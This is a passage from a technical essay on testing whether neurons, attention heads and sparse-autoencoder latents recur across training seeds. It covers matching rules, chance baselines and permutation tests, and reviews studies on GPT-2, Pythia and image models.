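Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint inherit its numbering, so researchers can match their components by index. For runs with separate initial weights, they need a matching rule that ignores position within the layer. They also have to decide whether a match must be in the same layer or can be a head that does the same job one layer later.

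### Matching by activity or by direction

One solution is to give both networks the same inputs and compare what their neurons do. If a neuron in run A is active on the same sentences as a neuron in run B, their outputs correlate, and a rule can accept pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold. *Convergent Learning* (2016), an early example, matched single units of two networks this way and found that some had one clear partner while others corresponded only as groups.

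However, correlation depends on the inputs. Two neurons that respond to different things will look alike if those things always occur together in the test sentences. For example, a neuron for anger and a neuron for exclamation marks could correlate on angry reviews but not on birthday greetings.

Studies of SAEs usually compare directions instead. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed activations. The cosine between two decoder directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Under a common rule, two latents count as the same if this cosine is above 0.7, meaning the angle is less than about 46 degrees.

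Directions can be compared directly only when both SAEs are trained on the same model. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, and neuron 412 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 412 in a separately trained model. Comparing directions across models requires aligning the models' activations first, and the alternative is to use correlation. This restriction is easy to overlook because most published numbers on matching latents come from SAEs that share a model.

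A threshold also does not define groups, because latent A can match latent B, and B can match C, while A and C are at right angles. This is possible because two angles of up to 46 degrees can add up to more than 90. Researchers comparing many runs therefore have to say whether a component must match a component in one reference run or whether all its copies must match one another.

### Best match or one-to-one

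Even with an agreed measure of similarity, researchers can pair components in several ways. The most lenient rule matches each latent in run A to the most similar latent in run B, even if that latent is already matched to another. A one-to-one rule matches each latent to at most one other. Researchers usually find such a pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the total similarity of the pairs.

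Suppose run A has latents a₁ and a₂, run B has b₁ and b₂, and the cosines are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The best-match rule matches both latents of run A to b₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because the total similarity of that pairing, 0.8 + 0.8, is higher than the 0.9 + 0.1 of the alternative. With a threshold of 0.7, both rules give two matches. With a threshold of 0.85, a₁ counts as recurring under the best-match rule, but no latent does under the one-to-one rule.

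Best-match pairing is suited to checking whether run B contains anything like a given component. But it can match many components in run A to the same latent in run B, and so exaggerate how much of run A recurs. One-to-one pairing avoids this but penalizes splits. If one run has a single latent for dates and another has separate latents for days and years, at most one of those two can be paired with the date latent.

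The share of latents that count as recurring can depend heavily on the matching rule. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on images of handwritten digits. About 48 percent of the latents recurred under the best-match rule with a threshold of 0.7. Only 1.7 percent recurred under a stricter rule, which matches latents one-to-one, separately for encoder and decoder directions, and requires both to give the same partner with a similarity above 0.7.

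The same change in training can make latents more reproducible under one rule and less reproducible under the other. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, the best-match figure fell from 48 to 43 percent, while the strict figure rose from 1.7 to 12.5 percent. Excluding the latents that the penalty left with almost no function from the denominator raises the strict figure further, to 22.5 percent.

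No rule is correct for every purpose, so a recurrence rate means little without the rule used to calculate it. Researchers should also choose the rule before they count, because the rate can range from 2 to 48 percent depending on the rule, and they could otherwise pick the one that gives the result they want.

### Matching by effect

Li's study directly tests whether latents that match by direction also do the same thing. It uses two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide a picture into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Li left these models unchanged and trained five SAEs with different seeds on the activations of one layer. The three main settings differed in the model, the layer or the number of latents.

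In each setting Li picked 128 latents from every SAE, 640 in all, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find each one's partner in the other four SAEs. This produced 2,560 pairs. For each pair, Li subtracted the first latent's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the partner. The mismatch between the two changes is

E = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

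where δ is the change from ablating the first latent, δ′ is the change from ablating its partner, and the sums run over 500 images that had played no part in training the SAEs. If the changes are identical, E is 0. If the partner has no effect at all, E is 1. A pair passes if E is at most 0.25, as it would be if the partner had the same effect at half the strength.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Pairs with similar directions | Of these, passed |
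|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

"Similar directions" here means that the encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7. No pair without similar directions passed, so similarity was necessary in these settings. It was not sufficient, because 208 of the 512 similar pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

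The pairs that passed are very unlikely to have done so by chance. Li matched latents to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When Li paired each latent with another latent's partner, none of 4,608 pairs passed. The share that passes depends on the cutoff, which Li chose. At layer 6, it ranges from 7.5 percent with a cutoff of 0.1 to 16.3 percent with 0.5.

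Comparing decoder directions alone can mislead. In a further check, Li copied each SAE, kept all decoder directions and shuffled the encoder directions among the latents. Every latent in the copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its original but was active at different times. None of the 640 pairs passed.

Li's formula for the mismatch at the edited layer, before the rest of the model runs, makes the reason clear:

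E_layer = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two latents' activity agrees across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever the value of r, the mismatch is at least 1 − c²ρ². Two latents that are always active together (ρ = 1) but have a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore have a mismatch of at least 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that Li allows. To meet that limit, the product of c and ρ must be at least 0.87. The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 therefore finds related latents but does not ensure that they could replace each other.

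This comparison takes less compute than the full test and predicted its result correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added it after seeing the main results, but on new images and new latents it remained more accurate than a rule based on directions alone.

Li also counted the latents that passed with their partners in all four other SAEs, and found 50, 211 and 368 out of 640 in the three settings. In the second setting, the average pass rate was 41 percent. If every latent had the same chance of passing and the tests were independent, about 3 percent of latents would have passed all four, but 33 percent did. The average therefore combines latents that nearly every SAE finds with latents that few do.

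All of this concerns SAEs retrained on unchanged models, so it doesn't show what the training of DINOv2 or SigLIP favours. To extend the test to retrained models, researchers would have to measure effects on something that means the same in both models, such as the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word. The final activations of two separately trained models are no more comparable than their neurons.

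### Direction, subspace or function

Some latents that have no individual match in another run may still lie in a subspace that recurs. A subspace is the set of all directions that can be made by combining a few given ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs across seeds and found that the unstable latents lie mostly in recurring subspaces. Different SAEs may divide the same subspace along different axes. In a four-dimensional subspace, for example, two sets of four perpendicular axes can be placed so that the cosine between any axis in one set and any axis in the other is 0.5 or -0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, none of the axes would match, although both sets describe the same subspace.

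Gerasimov and colleagues also report that stable latents carry most of the information the model needs for its predictions, while each unstable latent has little effect by itself.

When Li replaced the single partner with the best weighted combination of *all* latents in the second SAE, the number of pairs that passed rose only from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2, and by similar amounts in the other settings. A subspace can still recur as a whole even if no fixed combination of one SAE's latents reproduces the activations of a particular latent in another.

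A still coarser rule requires only that each run have something that does a given job. By this standard, the networks of Patil and colleagues look much more alike than their latents do. For the heat equation, each network's strongest correlation between a latent and a tested physical quantity averaged 0.85 across the three networks (standard deviation 0.04).

A component's function can be defined broadly or narrowly. The PolyPythias models of a given size mostly reach similar accuracy, but they agree only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher who defines a component's function as "helps answer science questions" will find it in more runs than one who defines it by its effect on each answer.

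The heat-adapted bacteria likewise shared more mutated genes than exact mutations, because different ways of disabling a gene had the same effect on fitness. Similarly, a network's loss depends on its outputs, so training doesn't favor one component over another if both have the same effect on every output and are equally easy to reach. If such components vary from run to run while their effect recurs, drift determines which one appears, and only the effect is a candidate for selection.

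This is a reason to match components by their effect where possible, and to treat low recurrence of exact directions as weak evidence against selection. But the effect has to be specific. Every competent language model has something that helps it with grammar, so counting any such component as a match would give a recurrence rate of 100 percent without identifying any component that training favoured.

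## How much recurrence would chance produce?

Biologists can calculate how many mutations a gene would collect by chance because they know the genome's genes and their lengths. Researchers can list a neural network's neurons and attention heads, but not everything a neuron might come to respond to, and no formula gives the share of runs in which a feature that responds to dates would appear by chance.

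To estimate how much recurrence chance would produce, researchers randomize something, such as the directions of the latents, the weights of the network or the training data. They then count matches in this randomized version, called a null, using the same matching rule they use on the real components. Whatever they leave unchanged is the same in both counts, so it can't explain why the real components recur more often. The more a null preserves, the harder it is to beat and the more explanations it rules out.

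### Random directions

The simplest null model replaces the second SAE's latents with random directions. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The activations of the smallest GPT-2 model have 768 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.036.

A best-match rule keeps only the highest cosine among M candidates. Under this null, the expected value of that highest cosine is at most

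√(2 ln M / d)

For SAEs with 16,384 latents, like those Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, this limit is 0.16, and the actual average is about 0.14. The usual threshold of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above zero, so random directions would practically never reach it.

This null underestimates how many matches chance would produce, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a single direction accounted for half of their variance, and the latents of two SAEs were drawn at random with the same uneven spread. About 30 percent of the latents in one SAE would then have a match above 0.7 among the 16,384 in the other, even though neither SAE had found a real feature.

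A fairer null uses random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, so they tend to lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of random direction and estimates the covariance from 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Gerasimov and colleagues measured fairly mild crowding. Their stable latents effectively occupy about 80 percent of the available dimensions, and their unstable ones occupy 59 to 65 percent. If random latents filled 60 percent of 768 dimensions evenly, the best chance match would still have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.19. But these figures describe thousands of latents together, and a small cluster among them could be dense enough to produce chance matches.

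Li tested geometry more directly by training SAEs on artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. Latents from real SAEs had the same effect as their matches in these SAEs in none of 2,560 pairs in the SigLIP setting and one of 2,560 at layer 11 of DINOv2, compared with 1,057 and 1,790 for pairs of real SAEs. Covariance alone therefore doesn't explain the recurrence in those two settings. Two real SAEs might still agree because they find the same clusters in the activations, which this test can't rule out because Gaussian data have no clusters.

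### Repeating the search

The best of many candidate matches looks good even when the components are unrelated, so the null has to go through the same steps as the real analysis, including picking the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show this for the related practice of comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the highest similarity. They built pairs of unrelated "models" out of random numbers. The highest similarity was greater with 128 layers than with two because there were more pairs to choose from. Correcting each similarity separately and then taking the highest did not solve the problem.

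By this standard, Li's control with reassigned partners is weaker than it looks. The Hungarian algorithm selected the original pairs for their similarity, but the reassigned pairs were not selected this way. The original pairs would therefore have matched better even if they were only the best of thousands of chance matches.

Li's control with random decoder directions does repeat the search, because the algorithm also looked for the best partners among the random directions. But these SAEs differ from the real ones in other ways too. In the SigLIP setting, they averaged 929 latents active at once, compared with 223 in the real SAEs, and they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Together, the controls make luck a very poor explanation for Li's matches, but they don't isolate what learning the directions contributed.

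### Randomly rotated neurons

When researchers match neurons by activity, a null of unrelated neurons is even easier to exceed. The correlation between two unrelated neurons over n independent inputs has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured correlations over 100 million tokens. If the tokens were independent, the best chance correlation among 98,304 neurons would be below 0.0005. Almost any two networks that process the same text would exceed that.

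Gurnee and colleagues therefore compare each neuron with random blends of real neurons. They multiply the activations of a layer in the second model by a matrix of random numbers, which approximately rotates them. Each blend is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, and together the blends carry the same information as the neurons did. If two models shared this information but not the individual neurons, a neuron in one model would match the best blend in the other about as well as the best neuron. The measure they use is the excess correlation:

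ϱ_i = average over models m of (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij)

where ρ_ij is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of model m, and ρ̄_ij is its correlation with blend j. They call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, a cutoff that about 1 percent of the neurons in their medium-sized GPT-2 model pass. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five small GPT-2 models, adopts the same baseline and cutoff.

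A high excess correlation is evidence that individual neurons recur, and not just the information in the layer, but the architecture could still be the reason. A transformer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neurons differ from random blends even before training. The baseline is also likely to be low for neurons that respond sharply to a rare input, because a sum of thousands of neurons matches them poorly. A low baseline makes it easier for these neurons to count as universal.

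Another drawback of subtracting the baseline is that it can favor a neuron with a weaker match over one with a stronger match. Suppose one neuron has a best match of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.30, while another has a best match of 0.65 and a baseline of 0.10. Their excesses are 0.45 and 0.55, so only the second neuron counts as universal.

A dispute over the similarity of whole layers shows that this can change a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues used a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. They compared language models with image models and took the highest score over all pairs of layers. To calibrate it, they shuffled the inputs of one model many times and found the value τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled maxima exceed. The calibrated score is

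(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

where s is the original score. Before calibration, better language models were more similar to image models, with a correlation of 0.86 between the score and the models' ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent convergence in CKA was an artifact.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration itself can produce this drop. The average CKA between randomly paired inputs is

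√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions over which their activations spread. The subtraction therefore penalizes models whose activations spread more widely. If a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05, its calibrated score is 0.26. If a larger one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20, its calibrated score is 0.19, and the order has reversed. For the LLaMA-1 language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared layers at a fixed depth and did not search for the best pair, the trend kept its sign.

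Shi and colleagues do not discuss neurons, so their criticism applies to excess correlation only by analogy. But excess correlation also subtracts a maximum whose size depends on the layer, so it is risky to compare the number of universal neurons between layers or between models of different sizes. It would be safer to repeat the rotation many times and count how often the best blend matches at least as well as the best neuron. If this happens in b of K rotations, the P-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1).

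### Untrained networks

Some structure may exist in a network before training. To find out how much, researchers can apply their method to networks with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

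- the trained model
- the model at step 0, with its original random weights
- the trained model with all weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance in each weight matrix
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) and the corresponding weights at the output
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random list of numbers each time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent representation

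The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and at most 32 could be active on a token. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and asked a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to explain what activates each one. They then showed it passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to use the explanation to judge which passages were marked correctly. Good explanations make this easy, so they used the model's success as the interpretability score.

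The randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, their scores overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of randomized networks about as well as those of trained ones. The versions that kept the trained model's means and variances resembled it more closely than the step-0 version did, possibly because they preserved the scale of its weights.

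Latents that respond to particular tokens explain much of the similarity. In the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model, one latent at layer 12 is active on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a randomized version, a latent at layer 20 is active on "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". Random weights turn each token into a consistent pattern of activations, which an SAE can find. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in toy models that random networks make their inputs easier to describe with a few active latents, but they did not establish which effect matters more.

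Latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in randomized networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Some of these later-layer latents were still easy to explain, such as one for economic development. Heap and colleagues stress that their result is about the scores, and that SAEs may still find features in trained networks that random ones lack.

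They didn't match latents between networks, so their study provides no recurrence rate for untrained models. It does suggest that single-token latents could recur often in untrained networks. If two such networks each have a latent for "papers", the two latents are active on the same tokens and would match by activity. Matching by direction would miss them, because directions in separately initialized networks aren't comparable. This is another reason the null has to use the same matching rule as the real count.

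An SAE can score high on interpretability without learning its directions freely. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, but kept either the encoder or the decoder directions at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.69 on detecting concepts with a few latents, compared with 0.72. Researchers therefore can't identify the genuine recurring latents by checking which ones are easy to explain.

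How often a feature is active matters too. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some active much more often than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE they tried recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. So two SAEs may agree on a feature because it is common enough for SAE training to find, and the random components used to estimate chance agreement should be active about as often as the real ones.

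### Networks trained on scrambled data

An untrained network lacks all the effects of training, including those unrelated to the meaning of the data. A stricter null would come from training new networks with different seeds on scrambled text and counting how often their components match. No published study appears to have done this. Li's experiment training SAEs on Gaussian activations comes closest, but it used the same image models as before, and only the SAEs learned from artificial data.

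The conclusion would depend on the kind of scrambling. Shuffling the words within each document destroys grammar but preserves topics, since a document about football still contains the same words. Drawing each word independently, at its usual frequency, destroys topics too. A football feature that appears with shuffled documents but not with independently drawn words would depend on which words occur together, not on their order.

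However, selection still operates in this null, because training on scrambled text favours whatever helps to predict that text. When the words are independent, the best prediction is each word's overall frequency. A component that encodes word frequencies would be useful on both scrambled and ordinary text, and might recur equally often in both. It would then fail to beat the null even though training favoured it.

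### Testing thousands of features at once

Suppose researchers take the 16,384 features of one network and look for each in nine other runs. They are interested in features that match in at least seven. If every feature has a 20 percent chance of a false match in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least seven false matches is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9−k), summed over k = 7, 8 and 9

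which is about 0.0003. Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the nine runs. Multiplied by 16,384, this gives about five features that appear to recur purely by chance. If the chance of a false match is 5 percent, the expected number is only about 0.0004. A fourfold change in the match rate changes the number of false discoveries by a factor of 12,000, so researchers need a good estimate of the rate.

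Using the average false-match rate for every feature can also greatly underestimate how many features recur by chance. Suppose a tenth of the features point in crowded directions and have a 50 percent chance of a false match in each run, while the rest have none. The average rate is still 5 percent, and if we applied it to every feature, we would expect only 0.0004 features to match in at least seven runs. But each of the 1,638 crowded features has a 9 percent chance of doing so, so about 147 would appear to recur.

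Chance matches of the same feature are not independent across runs. If a feature is falsely matched in one run, it is probably easy to match, so a false match in the next run is more likely. Features in real SAEs do differ widely in how often they recur. Gerasimov and colleagues compared one SAE with 95 others and found that most latents recurred in either nearly all or almost none of them.

A permutation test can account for this without a formula. Researchers would run the same documents through all ten networks, then shuffle the reference network's documents while keeping the other nine networks aligned with one another. Any remaining correlation between a reference feature and the other networks is accidental. If the nine networks contain similar components, a reference feature that matches one of them by accident will tend to match the others too, as in the real data. Gröger and colleagues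 preserve dependence in the same way by applying each shuffle to all layers of a model at once.

The researchers then count the features that match in at least seven runs, and repeat the shuffle and count a few hundred times. If the shuffled data average five such features and the real data have 200, about 2.5 percent of the 200 are probably false. Testing each feature separately would take more than 300,000 shuffles, because a standard correction requires a P-value of about 3 in a million to keep the risk of even one false positive among 16,384 features below 5 percent.

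Researchers who estimate chance recurrence by shuffling should shuffle whole documents rather than single tokens. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only if the shuffled items are interchangeable, which neighbouring tokens aren't. For example, a feature for French stays active through an entire French document. Shuffling single tokens would break up such stretches and make accidental correlations look rarer than they are. Document shuffling also leaves each token's position unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond only to position. These would still match after the shuffle, so the test would count their recurrence as chance.

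Shuffling documents doesn't affect matching by direction, because it doesn't change the decoder directions. Researchers would instead have to replace the reference directions with random ones that are clustered in the same way, again leaving the other nine runs unchanged.

### What beating each null rules out

| Null | What it preserves | Conclusion if real components recur more often |
|---|---|---|
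| Evenly distributed random directions, or shuffled documents | The number of candidates and the search | Not chance |
| Random directions with the real covariance | The overall spread of the activations | Not geometry, as far as covariance captures it |
| Randomly rotated neurons | The information in each layer | Not geometry, because individual neurons matter |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the input text | Not architecture |
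| Networks trained on scrambled data | The architecture, the training procedure and some statistics of the data | The component depends on the structure that scrambling destroyed |

None of these conclusions shows that training favoured the component. If training selected only the date feature in the earlier example, the number feature that accompanies it would still recur far more often than in random or untrained networks. Testing against any null in the table would give the same result for both features.

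A component can be useful even if it recurs no more often than expected by chance. If untrained networks nearly always have a latent for "papers", its recurrence after training is not evidence that training selected it. But training may still have favoured the underlying pattern because it helps to predict the next word.

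## What has been found by counting components across seeds?

Only about 1 to 4 percent of a language model's neurons pass the usual test for recurrence when researchers retrain the model with new seeds. If they keep the model fixed and retrain only the SAE, about half of the latents reappear almost every time. These figures don't show that latents recur more than neurons, because the studies retrained different things and used different matching rules. Recurring latents matter more to the loss than other latents do, but there is weak evidence that recurring attention heads matter less than other heads.

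### Neurons in five GPT-2 models

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds. In the model they used as the reference, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3 percent, exceeded their cutoff for universality. The share was also 1.3 percent in Pythia-160M, but 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, so size alone is a poor explanation for the difference between those two models.

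A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had one in all four. A neuron's best and worst matches differed by an average of 0.05 in correlation, and by 0.10 among universal neurons. But with only four comparisons, a component found in all of them could still have a true recurrence rate as low as 47 percent, by the formula for perfect scores.

Many universal neurons are easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own universal neuron. Others respond to the preceding token, the position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics such as places in Canada.

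In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. These roles are also distributed across the layers in a very similar way in all five models. Neurons that promote a group become more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress one become much more common at the very end. This pattern recurs even though most individual neurons have no close match in the other models.

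Gurnee and colleagues did not compare the effects of removing universal and other neurons, so their evidence on importance is indirect. Universal neurons have unusually large weights, and these models were trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Suppose training minimizes

L + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where w holds a neuron's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the two terms balance, so ∇L = −λw. Shrinking the neuron's weights by a small fraction ε would then raise the loss by about ελ‖w‖². By this reasoning, neurons with larger weights contribute more to the loss.

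The argument covers only small changes to a network that has reached a minimum, and real training rarely reaches one. Large weights were also a poor guide to interesting neurons, because most neurons with the very largest weights simply responded to the start-of-text marker.

Gurnee and colleagues forced one neuron with large weights to high values and compared it with 20 randomly chosen neurons. The model became less certain of its predictions, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. The loss rose when the model had been too cautious and fell when it had been too confident. This shows that the neuron can affect the loss, but not that recurring neurons matter more than others, because the researchers picked it for its weights.

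Universal neurons are active less often than others in the same layer, so frequent use does not explain why they recur. Part of this difference may come from the measure, which favours neurons that respond to rare inputs.

### Heads that attend to the preceding token

Attention heads are easier to compare across models than directions are, because their attention patterns are defined over the tokens themselves. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the preceding token. Training might plausibly select such heads because they give a model information about word order, which helps it predict the next word.

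Trott used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and tested them on ten English stories. For each head h, he calculated

R_h = Σ A_h(i, i−1) / (n − 1), summed over i = 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A_h(i, i−1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the one before it. He then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through 16 checkpoints.

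The timing was very regular. In all four sizes, strong attention to the preceding token emerged at around step 1,000, when the models had been trained on about two billion tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The curves of models of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. The agreement on when the rise begins is better evidence of regularity than these correlations, because any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly.

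The heads were less consistent in where they formed. In the smallest models, they tended to appear in either layer 3 or layer 4. Matching heads only within the same layer would therefore miss some that have the same attention pattern.

The earliest checkpoints are an untrained baseline. Strong attention to the preceding token developed only after hundreds of steps, so the architecture and initial weights did not produce it by themselves. Trott's results show that this attention pattern recurs, but he did not test whether the heads affect the models' predictions, so it is unknown from his results whether the pattern benefits the models.

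### Attention heads in general

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied all heads and used many more repeat runs in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, running each two-, four- or eight-layer configuration 50 times and each version of the 12-layer GPT-2 small five times.

To compare two heads, they gave both models the same prompt and calculated the cosine between the heads' attention matrices, which list how much each token attends to every other. They averaged the cosine over 100 prompts and, for each head, kept the highest average among heads in the same layer of the second model. A head's stability is the average of these highest scores over all the other runs.

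In an eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the last layer. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle layers. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, stability rose slightly but the pattern was similar.

A stability of 0.70 is not a recurrence rate of 70 percent. It could mean that every run has a moderately similar head, or that some runs have a near copy and others only a poor match. It is also hard to interpret without a null, because unrelated heads can have similar attention matrices. Consider one head that always attends to the preceding token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. In both, the first token can attend only to itself. Over a prompt of n tokens, the cosine between their matrices is

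√(H_n / n), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

This is 0.68 for a prompt of five tokens and 0.30 for one of 50, although the heads do quite different things. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, which they attribute to the greater variety of interactions between tokens. Some of the fall would probably occur even between unrelated heads.

Redundancy can also raise the score. Heads are most stable in the early and late layers, where they also most resemble other heads in the same model. If a layer contains several near copies of a head, a best-match search is more likely to find a similar head in another run. It would help to know whether a head matches its partner in another run better than it matches other heads in its own layer.

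The choice of optimizer also affected how consistently heads recurred across seeds. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made heads more stable in the deeper models but barely changed prediction quality.

Bali and colleagues also removed individual heads and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Within each layer, the correlation between a head's stability and this rise was small and noisy, but it tended to be negative. In later layers, removing unstable heads tended to raise perplexity more than removing stable ones.

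Redundancy could also produce this result. A head with several near copies is easy to match in another run, but removing it does little damage if the copies can perform the same function. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a similar difficulty with heads that link an ambiguous word to a clue, such as "lamb" to "marinated". Removing these heads made models worse at distinguishing the word's meanings but did not eliminate the ability, particularly in larger models with more redundant heads. Ablating one head at a time may therefore underestimate the importance of recurring heads.

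### Latents in 96 SAEs

Most counts of latents come from SAEs retrained on one fixed model. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed that SAEs can learn substantially different latents when only the seed differs. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each latent recurs.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2's layer 7, in the same order, so the seed changed only the initial weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, at most 64 of which could be active on a token. They then took one SAE as the reference and looked for each of its latents in the other 95, using the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

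The average recurrence rate was about 75 percent. Around 52 percent of the latents were stable, meaning they appeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. Another 10 percent were unstable, meaning they appeared in at most 5 percent of them. A second table in the paper gives 45 and 8 percent for what looks like the same setting, so the exact shares are uncertain. In this case, best-match and one-to-one pairing produced nearly the same set of matches.

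The kind of SAE mattered more. With an older design that penalizes activity but sets no fixed limit on active latents, 81 percent of latents were stable and only 0.3 percent unstable, but the SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for longer, increasing the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

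Stable and unstable latents respond to different things. Automatic explanations of unstable latents often mention fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while those of stable latents more often describe phrases or grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones. From the explanation alone, GPT-5 correctly identified which group a latent belonged to in 88 of 100 cases.

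As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable. The recurrence in the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on something that particular model learned, not just on the SAE method.

### Do the stable latents matter more?

Stable latents are active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. Removing a stable latent would therefore affect more tokens even if each activation mattered equally. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Based on these averages, this removes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group as from the stable group (4 × 0.18 against 0.44).

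They repeated the masking with ten random selections for each number of latents. Each time, they replaced GPT-2's layer 7 activations with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the masked latents, and measured how well GPT-2 predicted the next token. Masking even a large number of unstable latents raised the loss only modestly. Masking far fewer stable latents raised the loss and reduced the reconstruction's accuracy much more.

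Frequency of use therefore doesn't explain why stable latents are more important, at least on average. Part of the reason may be that they reach very high values more often. The experiment compares groups, so it doesn't show that every stable latent is important.

A second experiment supports the result. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near duplicates and initialized new SAEs with subsets of the pool. After brief training, SAEs initialized with the most recurrent latents reconstructed the activations almost as well as the originals. Those initialized with the least recurrent latents did worse than randomly initialized SAEs given the same amount of training.

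Unstable latents aren't just noise. Some latents in the successful new SAEs became less recurrent during the brief training, which suggests that less recurrent directions can help with reconstruction. Unstable latents also lie mostly in subspaces that recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs found the 80 features nearly every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Each SAE divided the plane differently, even though the 20 features were as real as the other 80.

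### Does frequency of use explain recurrence?

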